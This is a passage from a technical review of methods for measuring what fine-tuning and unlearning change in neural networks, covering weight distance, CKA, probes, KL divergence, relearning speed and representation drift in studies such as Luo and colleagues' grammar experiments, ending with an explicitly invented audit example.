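KL divergence compares only the final predictions. The Tuning Contribution (TuCo) of Nuti and colleagues measures how much the fine-tuned weights add during the computation, for a single prompt. It relies on the fact that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. At each layer, the method takes the fine-tuned model's current activations xₗ, passes them through both the base model's layer and the fine-tuned model's layer, and splits the result:

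PTCₗ = f_base(xₗ)

FTCₗ = f_tuned(xₗ) − f_base(xₗ)

PTC is the pretraining component and FTC the fine-tuning component. The method adds up each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt and compares their sizes:

TuCo = ‖Σ FTCₗ‖ / (‖Σ PTCₗ‖ + ‖Σ FTCₗ‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values. If the pretraining total has size 90 and the fine-tuning total has size 10, the score is 0.1. Nuti and colleagues checked that the fine-tuning component matters by making it up to 25% larger or smaller as the models ran. This changed the models' answers to political and religious questions and their scores on general knowledge tests.

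Researchers can compare TuCo across groups of test inputs. It was higher for chats than for excerpts of web text, separating the two with an AUC of 0.89 to 1.0 in eight of nine models and 0.63 in the other. For harmful requests, it was higher in English than in Swahili and Malayalam in all seven models tested. This fits the idea that models rely more on their pretraining when a language is unfamiliar. The pattern was less regular between other languages. In Llama 2 13B, the scores followed each language's share of the web, but in Gemma 7B, Japanese prompts usually scored lower than Swahili and Malayalam ones.

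Longer prompts can raise or lower the score. It fell as prompts included more examples of harmful behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, it rose as prompts included more examples of refusals, while a similar score based only on the two models' final activations fell at first. Nuti and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned parts of the network became more active even though the next word no longer changed.

However, the fine-tuning component doesn't capture every effect of fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the first layer, and every later layer amplifies the result. The later layers have the same weights in both models, so their fine-tuning component is zero, and TuCo counts all the amplification as part of the pretraining component. A small early change with a large effect can therefore have a low score. Contributions from different layers can also cancel. If one layer adds 10 in some direction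 and a later layer subtracts it, the total is zero, even though the layers in between received altered activations.

Nuti and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart the two models' final activations can be, which is lower when the fine-tuning component stays small throughout the network. But this limit grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer can pass on a change in its input at full size, the limit for 32 layers includes a factor of about 4 billion, so it guarantees little in practice.

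### Similar representations, different generalisation

If models with similar representations also make similar predictions, researchers might be able to infer off-distribution behaviour from representations, without searching for revealing prompts. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether they do in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They trained models of five widths, from 16 to 256 activations per token, with three random seeds for each width.

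All the models became almost perfect on new bracket patterns no deeper than those in training, but their accuracy varied on strings with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues then compared models of the same width. They used CKA to measure how similar the models' second-layer activations for matching brackets were, and counted how often two models chose the same closing bracket. As the models got wider, their activations became more similar, but they agreed less often on off-distribution strings.

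The choice of activations partly explains this result. CKA between the outputs of a later part of the same layer followed the agreement in predictions more closely during training, so the high similarity score came from activations that didn't determine the answer. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* reports a related weakness in the metrics it tested, including CKA and Procrustes distance, which responded more to what a probe could read from a layer than to how well the network performed.

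These models started from different random weights, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the reversal may not carry over to fine-tuning. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares a model trained on sequences of brackets with simplified versions of itself, which is closer to fine-tuning. The simplified versions matched the original fairly well on familiar patterns but consistently less well on most new ones.

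## What happens when several measures are applied to the same model

The measures disagreed on several models in the earlier sections. Glass and colleagues' models began refusing requests again while the edit that had stopped the refusals stayed in the weights. RL raised the test scores of Runwal and colleagues' models while CKA stayed above 0.998. In Tsatsos's models, the safety direction turned by up to 35°, but the old probe could still read it. These measurements describe finished models, so they don't show how the disagreements developed. Luo and colleagues tracked most of the six measures through the same fine-tuning runs, using a network trained on rules they had written.

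### Deleting rules from an artificial grammar

The training data came from the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar. Every string starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds the string has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol has six rules that produce six different pairs, which are synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol. No pair stands for two symbols, so every string has only one correct analysis.

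Luo and colleagues pretrained small transformers (12.6 million weights) to predict the next token of such strings. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level, which left about 344 million of the 11 trillion possible strings, and fine-tuned the models on strings that used only the remaining rules. The fine-tuning taught no new rules and did not explicitly penalise the deleted ones. The deleted rules stopped appearing in the training data, as French does when someone fine-tunes a bilingual model on English.

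To measure the output, they had the model write 8,192 strings at each checkpoint and counted how often it used a deleted rule. To measure the representation, they took a string x made of kept rules and swapped one pair for a deleted synonym, which gave a second string x′. They then compared the final-layer activations just before the last token:

q = average of h(x) · h(x′) / d

Here h is the list of activations, rescaled so that each has the same mean and spread, and d is the number of activations. A value near 1 means the model still treats the two pairs as synonyms. For comparison, they calculated the same score with a different symbol.

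They also fitted a linear probe at each checkpoint to read a symbol from strings built with kept rules, then tested it on strings where that symbol used a deleted rule. This tests whether the probe transfers between kinds of input, rather than from the base model to the fine-tuned one. The probe works on the strings with deleted rules only if the model represents deleted and kept synonyms in the same way.

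Finally, they measured how well the model predicted the last token of three kinds of string. One used only kept rules and another only deleted rules. The third used deleted rules earlier in the string, but the steps leading to the last token used kept rules. Predicting the last token of this third kind is like continuing a French passage in English, which requires understanding French but not writing it.

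The measures changed at very different times:

| Measure | Soon after fine-tuning began | Much later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted rules in the output | Fell from half of all rules to almost none | Almost none |
| Similarity of synonyms, q | Near 1 | Fell towards the score for different symbols |
| Probe tested on deleted rules | Near-perfect accuracy | Accuracy fell |
| Prediction after a context with deleted rules | Close to the best possible | Became worse |
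| Distance from the pretrained weights | Small | Kept growing |

The representations lasted orders of magnitude longer than the behaviour. A researcher who looked only at outputs would have reported complete forgetting long before the model lost the ability to interpret the deleted rules. The gap was also large in absolute terms, because fine-tuning ran for up to 10 million steps, ten times as long as pretraining on this grammar.

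A fall in q or in the probe's accuracy could also mean that the model had started to represent deleted rules in a new form. But its predictions worsened at about the same time, so it had at least stopped using whatever remained of those rules.

The outputs changed in order from the lowest level of rules to the highest. The time for level ℓ was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept, the top level took about 5.2 times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues derive this from the size of the first gradient step, which is smaller for higher-level rules because they have a weaker statistical link to the next token. However, the derivation assumes that the model only reweights fixed features. When they trained a simplified version of the network with this restriction, it matched the full network's timing only at the lowest level.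 It remains unexplained why the formula fits the other levels.

### Why the representations fade later

Luo and colleagues attribute the two timescales to two kinds of weight movement. With Adam, steps of about the learning rate η add up under a steady gradient but mostly cancel under random noise. If a change requires the weights to move a distance D, the number of steps t is

steady gradient: ηt = D, so t = D/η

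accumulated noise: η√t = D, so t = D²/η²

They propose that a steady gradient suppresses the deleted rules. Once the outputs fit the new data, the average gradient no longer acts to preserve or damage the old representations. But each batch of training strings still pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and these random movements slowly degrade features that the training no longer maintains.

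According to the two formulas, a learning rate ten times lower should make suppression take ten times as long and the loss of representations 100 times as long. Luo and colleagues tested this with learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. The curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when they multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate, and the curves for q and the probe coincided when they multiplied it by the square of the learning rate. The curves did not coincide when they swapped the two scalings. Late in training, the weight distance also grew with the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk.

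The other test changed the training objective. Ordinary training keeps making a rule less likely even after the model has almost stopped using it. The altered objective excluded any wrong token whose probability was less than about 1/3,000 of the top token's. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but q and the probe's accuracy declined just as before. Continued suppression therefore did not cause the damage to the representations.

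These tests are good evidence for the noise explanation in this network, and further experiments that directly controlled the weights also support it. When Luo and colleagues pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values at each step, the outputs changed as quickly as before, but the representations lasted longer. With a strong enough pull, they lasted the whole run. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights towards zero, could instead make the representations fade sooner. It acts over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is its strength. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, that is a million steps, so it would matter mainly in very long fine-tuning runs.

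Weight distance predicted suppression poorly, because suppression needed only a small change in the weights. But among runs that differed only in the strength of the pull, the models that stayed closer to their pretrained weights kept their representations for longer.

All these experiments removed options from the training data without adding new ones. When Luo and colleagues instead replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones, the models had to relearn that level and those above it. Learning new associations can therefore disrupt a network in a way this account of suppression and drift doesn't cover.

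### Relearning and prompting at different stages

Luo and colleagues measured relearning by retraining checkpoints from throughout the fine-tuning on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules a model used, close to the original 50%, and compared this with the count for a network trained from random weights. In the long period between suppression and the loss of representations, the upper three levels returned faster than the new network learned them. After the representations had faded, only the top level returned faster.

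But relearning began to slow while the probe's accuracy was still close to 1. During that period, training kept making the deleted rules less probable, so relearning had more suppression to undo. Relearning speed therefore reflects both how much information about the rules remains in the model and how strongly training has suppressed them.

The lowest level shows this most clearly. A new network learned it in very few steps, and every fine-tuned model took longer, even when its representations were intact. The savings score for this level would therefore be negative, which someone could easily mistake for evidence of erasure. These relearning results come from a single random seed, so the exact times are uncertain, but the lowest level was slow to return at every checkpoint.

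Prompting was even less effective at revealing what the model retained. Luo and colleagues gave the models the first half of a string to complete, in which about half the rules were deleted ones. Once suppression had set in, nearly all the rules in the models' continuations were kept ones. The symbol at the top of the continuation usually fitted the first half, which showed that the models had understood it. Much later, they began to write continuations that didn't fit, but only when the first half contained deleted rules.

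Prompts containing deleted rules therefore did not get the model to use those rules again, even when it could still interpret them. In the French example, the model would read a French paragraph, understand it and continue in English. Checking whether the continuation makes sense would be a better test of its French than checking whether it is in French.

### From the grammar to French and code

To test whether this happens with natural language, Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with about 34 million weights on web documents that mixed English and French. They used machine translation to produce each sentence in both languages, then picked one version at random. They fine-tuned the model on English alone for 100,000 steps.

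The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French changed mainly after that point. To detect the change, Luo and colleagues compared the model's activations for a French sentence with those for the same sentence with its middle words shuffled. If the two sets of activations become more alike, the model has become less able to distinguish a coherent sentence from a jumbled one. This similarity rose quickly for French after about 100 steps.

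They also measured how much a French passage helped the model predict the next sentence in English, compared with unrelated French sentences. Before the change, French context helped as much as English context did. By the end, French context helped little more than it did for a model that had never trained on French.

The model also became slower to relearn French in the same period. Retraining on both languages from the checkpoint at 100 steps restored its French almost immediately to the level of the original bilingual model. From the checkpoint at 1,000 steps, it needed much more training, almost as much as a model pretrained only on English. The checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly when the model lost most of its advantage over the English-only one. An output test would have given the same result at both checkpoints, despite the large difference in how quickly the model could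 relearn French.

Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the model on French and tested its English, and when they replaced French with Turkish. The Turkish result makes it less likely that the pattern depends on English and French being similar.

The noise explanation is less certain here than for the grammar. The language models were fine-tuned at only one learning rate, 0.00006, so the test that distinguished 1/η from 1/η² scaling could not be repeated. At that rate, a hundred random steps would move a weight by about 0.0006, whereas a hundred steps in the same direction would move it by 0.006. A steady gradient may therefore have caused some of the change in the French representations. The onset at about 100 steps would probably vary with the model, the data and the learning rate, so it shouldn't be treated as a general threshold.

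Evidence from larger models is thin. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python files rewritten to use either only four-space indentation or only one way of inserting values into text. They tested whether the models would stop writing the other styles before losing their representations of them. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases", so their conclusion that it is a general phenomenon in natural language goes beyond the evidence. The separation is well supported for the small grammar models and reasonably well supported for one small bilingual design.

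### Representations that change while refusals do not

In Luo and colleagues' models, outputs changed first and representations later. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues appear to have found the reverse in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026). They fine-tuned four models on conversations chosen to be helpful, harmless or a mixture of both, and measured how the activations changed during training.

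Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points. In this study, each point was the list of activations at the last token of one prompt. The method joins any two points closer than a chosen distance and gradually increases that distance, recording when separate groups merge and when loops form and fill in. The result depends only on distances between points, so rotating the cloud doesn't change it, which is also true of CKA. Malhotra and colleagues compared these records between successive checkpoints to estimate how fast the shape was changing.

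Most of the change came early. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the share of change in the first third of training was larger than expected from a random ordering of the checkpoints. In runs with more frequent checkpoints, the rate of change peaked within about the first 20 steps. Meanwhile, the three pretrained models, TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B, refused only about 2–3% of harmful requests throughout. The refusal rate of Phi-3-mini, which was already instruction-tuned, rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the data.

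The pretrained models' outputs changed along with their representations, but in ways that a count of refusals could not detect. Malhotra and colleagues also measured how fast the next-token probabilities were changing. In nine comparisons, this rate peaked at the same checkpoint as the change in shape four times and one checkpoint later five times. Checkpoints were five steps apart, so any lead by the change in shape was very short. Refusal was a coarse measure because it was based on only 60 prompts, where 2–3% is one or two refusals.

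It is also unclear whether the early change had much to do with safety. During the initial burst, Malhotra and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the helpful, harmless and mixed runs in any of the three models they tested for this. The models may have been adapting to something common to all the data, such as the conversational format. Simpler statistics, such as the average position and spread of the points, also showed the burst but settled sooner.

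These results are compatible with Luo and colleagues' because the representation measures capture different properties. The shape of the whole cloud can change while the model still treats two synonyms alike, in which case q would stay near 1. Neither study shows whether representations or outputs generally change first.

### The layers that change and the layers that matter

Measures can also disagree about where a change is. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are the ones that matter most for the new task. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) to Llama 2 7B, using six datasets that covered sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation.

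Li and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed attention patterns, which describe how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. They calculated the KL divergence between the patterns before and after fine-tuning and averaged it over each layer. They also used CKA, which showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the network.

They measured importance with edge attribution patching, which treats the network as a graph whose edges carry signals from one component to a later one. Suppose a model correctly classifies "a sometimes tedious film" as negative. The researcher masks "tedious" in a copy of the sentence, then estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would fall if a single edge carried the signal from that copy instead. A large fall means that the edge is important to the classification.

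Running the model again for every edge would be slow, so the method estimates the effect from a gradient:

importance = |average of g · (a(x) − a(x′))|

Here a(x) − a(x′) is the difference between the original and corrupted signals, and g is how strongly the preference for the right answer responds to a small change in the signal. For example, if the signals differ by 0.2 in a direction where the preference changes by 3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. This assumes that the rate stays constant between the two signals, so the estimate will be wrong if the response levels off or reverses.

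Li and colleagues checked the method by replacing the signals on the 400 highest-ranked edges. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The ranking is therefore informative. But replacing random edges also did a lot of damage, so a high rank doesn't mean that a model depends on those edges alone.

Important edges were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones. Li and colleagues describe the relationship as weak but give no correlation coefficient.

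A weak relationship between importance and change shouldn't be surprising. The importance scores come from the fine-tuned model, and a component can be essential to a task without changing. If the base model already represents whether a review is positive, fine-tuning may only have to connect that information to the right answer. The layer that computes the sentiment would then score high on importance and low on change. Comparing these importance scores with the base model's would show which components became more important during fine-tuning.

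The scores also depend on how the input is corrupted. For translation, Li and colleagues masked the entire English sentence, which removes far more information than masking one relevant word. They tested the choice of mask on a sentiment task in GPT-2 Small. Using other words in place of the original mask gave rankings that correlated with the original ranking at 0.71 to 0.72, so the broad pattern was fairly stable in that case, but the exact ranking changed.

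Li and colleagues also tested whether changes to important components cause forgetting. They identified components that mattered for two tasks, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one task. In all nine combinations, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, freezing any part of a network limits how much it can change, so the experiment needs a control that freezes the same number of randomly chosen components.

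### Which measure best predicts forgetting?

If the measures disagree, one might choose the measure that best predicts a practical outcome. CKA has had modest success at this. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) trained 96 versions of Llama-3-8B. For 64 of them, the training texts included sentences in which related words replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives or all three. The other 32 were controls trained on the unaltered sentences. Iyer and Shani calculated CKA for the 48 models, including controls, in the experiments where the replacements were broader terms, such as "vehicle" for "bus".

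Models that had moved further from the base model tended to fit their training text better but predict new text worse. Greater change, measured as lower CKA, had a reported rank correlation of −0.38 with training loss and a correlation of 0.35 with perplexity, a measure of prediction error on new text. Both correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but their squares are only 0.14 and 0.12, so the amount of change explains little of the variation. The type of text may also account for some of it, since models trained on scientific abstracts had an average CKA of 0.751, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for the others.

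The models that changed most were also not the best at later tasks. Replacing all three types of word produced the lowest CKA (0.743) and replacing verbs the highest (0.810), but the verb models had the best average accuracy in six of eight settings. Iyer and Shani conclude that what changes matters more than how much. However, the matching controls, which had no word replacements, already had CKAs of 0.760 and 0.805. This accounts for about two-thirds of the gap and weakens the comparison.

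Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make a much stronger claim for KL divergence. They compared possible predictors of forgetting, which they defined as a fall in performance on earlier tasks. Their preferred measure is

average over new-task inputs x of KL(p_base(· | x) ‖ p_tuned(· | x))

It requires no data from the earlier tasks. This formula puts the base model first, so its values aren't comparable with KL divergences calculated in the opposite order.

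The researchers developed the idea in a small image classifier, which they could train many times. The network first learned to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different sets of labels were correct. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. SFT used one arbitrarily chosen set of correct labels, while RL rewarded any correct answer.

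RL caused less forgetting than SFT at the same accuracy on the new task. But when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the RL and SFT results fell on a single curve that explained 96% of the variation. They also calculated the set of correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence from the base model. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This experiment matters because it changed the KL divergence deliberately, and forgetting changed as predicted.

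Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. A curve based on KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and they attribute the rest to noise in the measurements. The size of the weight change, the share of weights changed and the rank of the gradients did not predict forgetting consistently, so they rank KL divergence above all three.

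Later results suggest the relationship is less reliable outside their experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL produced smaller KL divergences and less forgetting than SFT. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Some models with a larger KL divergence forgot less. The estimates used only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation.

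*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a more direct conflict. In two models fine-tuned on one dataset, larger KL divergences went with more forgetting of maths and instruction-following. On another dataset, BioASQ, the correlation was often negative. But each correlation rests on only six results, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. These results cast doubt on the idea that larger KL divergences always go with more forgetting, but they are too few to rule out a general tendency.

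KL divergence would not measure erasure even if it were reliably linked to benchmark scores. In Luo and colleagues' grammar models, predictions on the fine-tuning data had almost stopped changing long before the old representations faded. KL divergence on that data would probably have changed very little later, when the models lost most of their ability to recover the deleted rules quickly.

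## How to interpret measures that conflict

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to calculate most of the measures exactly, and even there they disagree. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden layer is h = Wx and the output is y = v · h, with

W = [1 0; 0 1] and v = (1, 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows of W. There is no bias or nonlinear function, so y = x₁ + x₂. Think of x₁ as French and x₂ as English. Now make three separate changes to this base model:

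- Change A sets v₁ to 0. The hidden layer still contains x₁, but the output ignores it.
- Change B sets W₁₁ to 0, so x₁ never reaches the hidden layer.
- Change C rotates the hidden layer by 90 degrees and rotates v with it. W becomes [0 −1; 1 0] and v becomes (−1, 1). The hidden layer is now (−x₂, x₁), and the output is still x₁ + x₂.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | x₂ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
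| Relative weight distance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| CKA of the hidden layer with the base model | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Base model's probe for x₁ | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Retrained probe for x₁ | Works | Fails | Works |
| Coefficient of x₁ restored by one training step | 0.2 | 0.2 | Nothing to restore |

The base weights have a Euclidean size of 2. A and B each move one weight by 1, so their relative distance is 1 / 2, or 0.5. C moves all four entries of W by 1 and v₁ by 2, so its relative distance is √8 / 2, or about 1.41. C moves the weights most, but it is the only change with no effect on the output.

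A and B give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. The total weight distance can't either, although calculating it separately for W and v would show which one changed. Their hidden layers do differ. Because x₁ and x₂ are independent, no probe of any kind could recover x₁ from B's hidden layer.

Relearning gives a less obvious result. Suppose both networks train on the original target, x₁ + x₂, by plain gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1. In A, the first step raises v₁ and W₂₁ from 0 to 0.1. Each opens a route from x₁ to the output worth 0.1, so the coefficient of x₁ rises to 0.2. In B, the step raises W₁₁ and W₂₁ to 0.1, with the same total. As long as the output ignores x₁ and handles x₂ correctly, the first step restores

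η(‖v‖² + ‖w₁‖²)

where η is the learning rate and w₁ is the column of W that multiplies x₁. The bracket is 1 + 1 for A and 2 + 0 for B. A kept the representation of x₁, while B kept the weight that reads it.

A network with both v₁ and W₁₁ at 0 would restore only 0.1. If this network were the control that never had the ability, B would relearn twice as fast as the control, even though B's hidden layer contains no trace of x₁. Fast relearning shows that something useful survived in the weights, but it may be only the readout.

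### Changes that leave the output alone

C is one of infinitely many changes that don't affect the output. In a two-layer linear network, multiplying W by any invertible matrix and v by its inverse leaves the output the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of equivalent solutions for such networks. When they moved a network at random through this set, a linear decoder fitted to its starting hidden layer soon failed, although the network did the task just as well. They also trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same.

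Some of these changes also affect CKA. In change D, W₁₁ becomes 10 and v₁ becomes 0.1. The output is still x₁ + x₂, and the old probe for x₁ still works. But CKA with the base model is 101 / √(2 × 10,001), which rounds to 0.71, the same as for B, even though B destroyed half of the information in the hidden layer and D destroyed none. Metrics based on canonical correlation analysis would show no change for D because, as Ding and colleagues point out, invertible linear transformations don't affect them.

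Ordinary training probably doesn't produce changes as extreme as D's. Braun and colleagues prove that the equivalent networks least sensitive to noise in their weights all arrange their inputs in the same way, up to a rotation. D is far from this group. If every weight receives a little independent noise of the same size, D's expected squared error is about 17 times the base model's. Their analysis leaves out how training selects a solution, so it shows which changes are possible but gives little evidence of how often fine-tuning makes them.

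### Where the disagreements come from

Measures conflict partly because they examine different things. Weight distance covers all the weights, CKA compares one layer's activations, and a behavioural test covers only the output. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) compared several measures on 48 runs that fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, on satellite images or pet photographs. It also measured how much of CLIP's original accuracy each run kept on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images. The rank correlation with retained accuracy was 0.96 for CKA, which measures similarity, and −0.84 for weight distance, so the two mostly agreed. This is partly because the learning rates differed by a factor of more than 30, and a higher rate tends to increase both how much the network changes and how much it forgets.

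The exception in Xia's study resembles A and B. Training only the last block, near the output, at a learning rate of 0.0001 moved the weights further than training the whole image encoder at 0.00003. Yet the model with only its last block trained kept 83.8% of its original accuracy, while the one with the whole encoder trained kept 22.3%.

Measures also ignore different transformations, so they can conflict even on the same activations. In the image classifiers of Yong and colleagues, the unlearning method SCRUB shifted the average activations for the forgotten class in nearly the same direction as retraining without that class (cosine 0.925). But the CKA with the retrained models was 0.517, lower than the original model's 0.580. Both results can be right, because the cosine uses only the averages and CKA subtracts them. On the other classes, the cosine was −0.280 and the CKA 0.819, so the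 average moved partly in the opposite direction from retraining, while the arrangement of activations around the average stayed fairly similar to that in the retrained models.

The test inputs affect the result as much as the formula does. B's CKA is 0.71 if x₁ and x₂ vary equally, but almost 1 on inputs where x₁ hardly varies. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, a retrained probe can predict x₁ quite well from x₂ alone, even though B has deleted x₁.

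*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined language models that looked adequately unlearned when tested on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases of the same facts, their scores differed from the never-learned level by an average of 2.82 nats in the direction of remembering, which is a factor of about 17 in probability.

Finally, some measures depend on a training budget. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on 20 examples of a forgotten class for 50 steps, and did the same with a control that had never seen the class. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the control on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. These are single runs at one budget, so a longer test might have changed either result. The length of the original fine-tuning matters too. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the same model would have passed or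 failed a probe test depending on when they stopped fine-tuning.

### Common patterns and what to test next

The table assumes that each difference is larger than the spread between reruns. "Control" means a model that never had the ability.

| Pattern | Possible readings | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old behaviour gone, CKA near 1, both probes work | Fine-tuning changed the readout, or removed a low-variance feature that the probe doesn't need | Put the base model's later layers back; probe for narrower abilities |
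| Old behaviour gone, both probes fail | The information is gone from this layer, or it is at another layer or word, or in a nonlinear form | Probe other layers and words; try a more flexible probe, also on the control |
| Behaviour unchanged, old probe fails, retrained probe works | The representation rotated and later layers adjusted | Compare the activations with and without the best rotation |
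| Behaviour unchanged, CKA low | Uneven stretching, one extreme input, or a change that the tested prompts don't reveal | Remove the largest activations; try the old probe; widen the range of prompts |
| Probes work, relearning is slow | Strong suppression, general damage, an unsuitable learning rate, or a probe that relies on the wording | Teach an unrelated skill; plot the whole relearning curve; fit the probe on the control |
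| Probes fail, relearning is fast | The readout survived, the information is elsewhere, or the relearning data taught the answers | Test on held-out facts; compare with the control |
| Old behaviour gone on familiar prompts but present on others | A conditional wrapper, or prompts of unequal difficulty | Use matched prompts that differ in one property |
| Weights moved little, new behaviour survives later training | The later data never opposed the behaviour, or a small change is stable | Add a few examples that oppose it |

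A positive result for one interpretation doesn't rule out the others. For example, a model may have a new readout and also have lost part of what the old readout used.

### Working from cheap tests to costly ones

Comparing the weights takes minutes, so it should be done first. The number format and learning rate should be reported with the results. But weight distance is a poor basis for choosing between models. Xia compared the runs with nearly the best accuracy on a set of texture images. The run whose weights had moved least kept only 23.0% of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100, while another kept 86.2%.

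The next step is to test the model's outputs on prompts that include paraphrases and formats absent from the fine-tuning data. If the old ability still appears on some of these prompts, that can be enough to show that fine-tuning did not erase it, without a relearning experiment. The report should give the prompts, the number of answers to each and the sampling settings.

Recording activations takes one pass through each model. After that, CKA, Procrustes distance, the unrotated difference, the shift in the averages and both probes all take little compute. Repeating the measurement on other text is a useful check that takes little extra work. When Billa replaced the 290 test inputs with random Wikipedia sentences, the ranking of the training objectives didn't change. The report should include the results for every layer.

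Raw values aren't comparable between models. Li and colleagues measured attention-pattern changes of about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but only 0 to 1 in Llama 2 7B.

These measurements can start before fine-tuning ends. In Xia's runs, CKA after the first of six passes through the data predicted the final ranking as well as CKA at the end did. But by then, the typical run had already undergone 40% of its total weight change, so an early measurement may be less informative if the learning rate rises more slowly.

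Reruns and controls take more work. Yong and colleagues used the differences between their ten retrained models as a reference range. They resampled the ten models 10,000 times, recalculated the range each time and counted how often the unlearned model fell outside it. They reported a detected difference if this happened in at least 95% of the resamples, no sign of a difference if it happened in 5% or fewer, and an inconclusive result otherwise. The inconclusive category is worth copying because it discourages people from drawing a firm conclusion from a few noisy runs.

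The next step is to intervene, for example by copying activations or layers between the models. It helps to both disrupt the important components and test them alone. Li and colleagues did both and found that the components alone preserved at least 90% of performance. The report should include the same intervention on randomly chosen components for comparison.

Relearning and further training come last because they require many runs. Trying three learning rates with three seeds each on the fine-tuned model and one control takes 18 runs, and a second set of relearning data doubles that. The choice of data can determine the result. Yoon and colleagues found that training on similarly phrased text restored more of the lost knowledge than training on text containing the missing names.

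Studies also set their relearning budgets in incompatible ways. Xu and colleagues matched the amount of relearning data to the size of the forget set, Yong and colleagues counted passes through the data until accuracy reached 90%, and *UNO* stopped after 50 steps. "Resistant to relearning" means something different in each, so a report should give the data, steps, learning rates and threshold, and preferably the whole relearning curve.

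### An invented audit

This example and its numbers are invented. A company fine-tunes a 24-layer bilingual model on English customer-service conversations for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.00001. An auditor wants to know how this affected the model's French. The auditor has five fine-tuning runs with different seeds and, as a control, one model of the same design pretrained on English and Turkish. The probes read layer 12 and predict either the topic of a French sentence or the grammatical gender of a French noun. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so the control can't have learned it from Turkish.

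| Measurement | Base model | Fine-tuned, five seeds | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative weight distance from base | 0 | 2.9–3.1% | Not comparable |
| French continuations, customer-service prompts | 97% | 0–1% | 0% |
| French continuations, recipe prompts | 98% | 1–3% | 0% |
| CKA with base on French text | 1 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.55 |
| Topic probe from base (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.90–0.92 | Not comparable |
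| Topic probe, retrained (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.72 |
| Gender probe, retrained (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.73–0.76 | 0.70 |
| Steps until half of continuations are French | None needed | 260–300 | 320 |

The weight distance is unremarkable, since steps in random directions would give about 2.2% for weights with a typical size of 0.02. The model has stopped writing French on recipe prompts as well as customer-service prompts, so the change isn't limited to the training topic.

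The topic probes conflict with relearning. The probes suggest that French topics are almost intact, and the control's 0.72 shows that wording explains only part of their success. But the savings score is just 0.06 to 0.19, which looks like erasure. The table of patterns lists several explanations for this. The auditor first teaches both models an invented vocabulary. The fine-tuned model takes 150 steps and the control takes 145, so general damage is unlikely. Other learning rates give similar savings.

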